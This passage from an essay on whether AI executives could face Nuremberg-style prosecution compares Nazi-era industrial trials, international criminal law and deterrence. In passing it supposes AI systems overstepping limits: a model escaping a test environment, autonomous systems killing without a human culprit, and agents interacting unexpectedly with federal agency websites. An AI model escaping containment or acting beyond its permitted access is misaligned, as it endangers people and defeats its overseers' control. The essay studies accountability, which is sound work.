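| Existing law | Murder and plunder were crimes; aggressive war was disputed | Reckless killing is a crime; training a powerful model is not | Partly |
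| Who would judge | Judges from the countries that had won the war | Probably an American judge and jury | No |

The most important difference between AI leaders and the Nazi defendants is intent. Eichmann, whom Elmore mentions, had the job of sending people to their deaths, whereas AI leaders are accused of risking lives they would prefer to save. The defendants in the Doctors' Trial are a slightly closer match, since some of their experiments were meant to help save German airmen. But they knew that the prisoners they experimented on would suffer or die.

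The comparison with Nuremberg is unfair as a description of what AI leaders have done, because no AI developer has committed a mass crime. It is more useful as an argument about who can be held responsible. After the Nuremberg trials of ministers and industrialists, an AI executive could not escape a charge by saying that the company made the decision.

### Which ruling each side could cite

A prosecutor would begin with the Krupp case, where the judges thought that most defendants had risked only their jobs by refusing slave labour. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX* records the judges' view that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the victims they exposed to death and starvation every day. By this reasoning, a threat cannot excuse someone who avoids it by doing something much worse to others, and losing a race to a competitor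 is a far smaller harm than a catastrophe.

Krupp's lawyers also argued that the emergency in the German war economy justified taking property from occupied countries. The judges rejected this plea because the rules of war also bind a country that is losing. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces this part of the judgment. A prosecutor could use the ruling against the argument that the United States must hurry to develop AI because of China. However, Krupp's managers had broken an existing rule, and no such rule forbids a company to train a powerful model.

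The prosecutor might also quote Paul Hebert's separate opinion in the Farben case, though his view was in the minority. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, Hebert thought necessity should not be a complete defence there, because Control Council Law No. 10 let judges treat government orders only as a reason for a lighter punishment.

The defence would prefer the majority's view in Farben, that nobody could be convicted over the war without proof that he knew of the plan for it. Lustig explains that the main tribunal had already held that rearmament was a crime only as part of such a plan. It had acquitted Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, of waging aggressive war, though it convicted him of other crimes. A lawyer for an AI executive could likewise argue that building a dangerous technology is not a crime without a criminal purpose, and that believing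 AI to be dangerous is not the same as knowing about a particular disaster.

Other parts of the Farben and Flick rulings would help the defence less. The Farben judges called the directors "followers and not leaders", a description that fits poorly with people who founded AI companies and set the speed at which they compete. Working in Berlin, far from the daily running of the plants, helped Flick's directors in their defence, but an AI chief executive often approves a model's release personally. Most of the Flick defendants could also plead fear of the secret police, a threat AI leaders do not face.

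None of these rulings binds a modern court. Heinrich Kronstein, a law professor and critic of private power, doubted in 1953 that the Krupp judges had established any principle about what powerful private citizens owe to society. Lustig quotes him as saying that the deeper problem was the responsibility of people who hold real power but are themselves "subject to political power."

### Whether current international law would cover it

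A new Nuremberg-style trial would need an international crime to prosecute. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) explains how people can be guilty of war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide when AI is involved. Building a dangerous system is not itself one of these crimes. A crime against humanity, for example, requires an attack on civilians, so an accident would not qualify.

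The required state of mind is another obstacle. Unless a particular crime has a different rule, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. Knowing that the result would happen "in the ordinary course of events" is enough, but judges of the International Criminal Court have read this as close to certainty. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent believes that it probably will not happen. Recklessness and negligence are usually not enough, so developers who merely tested a system badly would probably escape an international charge.

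International courts have sometimes accepted recklessness as enough for guilt, as the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did for the war crime of attacking civilians. Coco imagines a general who uses an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for soldiers before, and the weapon destroys a school. That general might be guilty under the tribunal's approach. It would not cover an executive whose model escaped from a test in peacetime, because war crimes can only happen in armed conflict.

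Other rules punish people who help with someone else's crime or fail to stop their subordinates from committing one. These rules are difficult to apply to what some scholars call a "hard AI crime", harm that no person's criminal act explains. If a fully autonomous system did the killing, there would be no criminal for the developer to have helped. Coco also doubts that a commander can be responsible for a machine in the way a commander is responsible for a soldier, because a machine cannot be a subordinate in the legal sense.

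The law is much better suited to a developer that keeps supplying AI to a group it knows is using it to commit atrocities. That developer could be guilty of contributing to the group's crimes. The court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch on a similar basis for supplying gas to the SS. Coco suggests governments could consider lowering the required state of mind for some forms of participation. Strict liability for especially dangerous uses of AI is another possibility, but he says it would depart significantly from the traditional principles.

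Even with a suitable crime, it would be hard to get the defendants into court. The International Criminal Court can try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory, so Americans would not be automatically exempt if people died in Europe. But the United States would be very unlikely to hand over its citizens, and it could veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to create a special tribunal. The Allies could try Germany's leaders because they had occupied Germany, and no similar occupation of the United States is likely.

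### Whether the threat would make anyone safer

Baker and Elmore both hope that fear of prison will change how executives behave. For the largest disasters, that fear may add little to the ones they already have. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, that half of those disasters would kill everyone, and that the other half would carry a 50 percent chance of prison. The chance of prison is then 2.5 percent, and the chance of being killed is 5 percent. Someone who has accepted the risk of death is unlikely to stop because of the smaller risk of prison.

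People don't always reason like this. An executive may find it easier to picture a courtroom than the end of the world, and Baker's smaller disasters are more likely to happen and more likely to leave evidence for prosecutors. The threat of prosecution might therefore do most to improve everyday precautions, such as sealing off a test environment. Slabe expects few convictions from the corporate offence he proposes, and says its purpose is to change the industry's practices and its attitude to risk.

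Elmore's version could also backfire, because leaders who expect trials to follow a pause have another reason to prevent one. One reader who responded to Elmore would instead treat leaders as heroes if they stopped soon, and demand an international tribunal only if a serious disaster came first. This gives leaders a better reason to stop, but people who took the same reckless risk could be celebrated or imprisoned depending on luck.

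A more immediate worry is that executives will stop talking about the danger. If a public warning can prove recklessness, a careful lawyer will advise against giving one. This matters in civil cases too. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would still let victims sue a reckless developer, so their claims could depend on what its leaders had said they knew. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

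Speeches may be less useful in court than Elmore assumes. In April 2026 the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI barred Stuart Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe in front of the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). That case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business, so the ruling is only a limited guide. But a judge in a trial over hacked traffic lights might also worry that talk of extinction would frighten jurors without helping them decide the case. Test results and emails about the system that failed would be much stronger evidence.

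Outsiders seldom see that kind of evidence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI developers reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to verify their claims or establish who is liable. Prosecution could lead developers to disclose even less if it punishes the companies that disclose the most.

OpenAI's recent experience shows how legal action might discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency when its models behaved unexpectedly. It then disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two federal agencies. About a week later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI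 over incidents involving its AI models*). He sued it in November. However, OpenAI made its September disclosures even though fifteen states had been demanding its records since August.

Prosecutors and legislators could reduce the problem by making it safer to report an incident than to hide it. American aviation regulators generally do not punish pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, although this does not cover accidents or crimes. Legislators could also base guilt on whether a company took proper precautions, as Slabe proposes. A leader who had never mentioned the danger would then be no safer from prosecution than one who had warned about it for years.

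### Punishment after the event

If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to hold a trial. A somewhat smaller catastrophe might leave survivors but destroy the courts or kill the people responsible. Even if a trial were possible, punishment would not bring back the dead. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any victim, insurer or business using the model could absorb.

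Trials therefore cannot be the main protection against the worst outcomes. A criminal law can still help if it applies before the harm occurs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, people who illegally developed superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Casar said was also the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorization. Their companies would lose the right to do business. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

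Such a law would answer the "no crime without law" objection, because everyone would know the rule in advance. Prosecutors also would not have to wait for a disaster. But the bill bans systems capable of surpassing human abilities, and a developer may not know whether a model can do this until after training it. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply, though it might miss a dangerous model that needed less. Someone would also have to check what companies were training, or the government might not learn of a violation until after a disaster.
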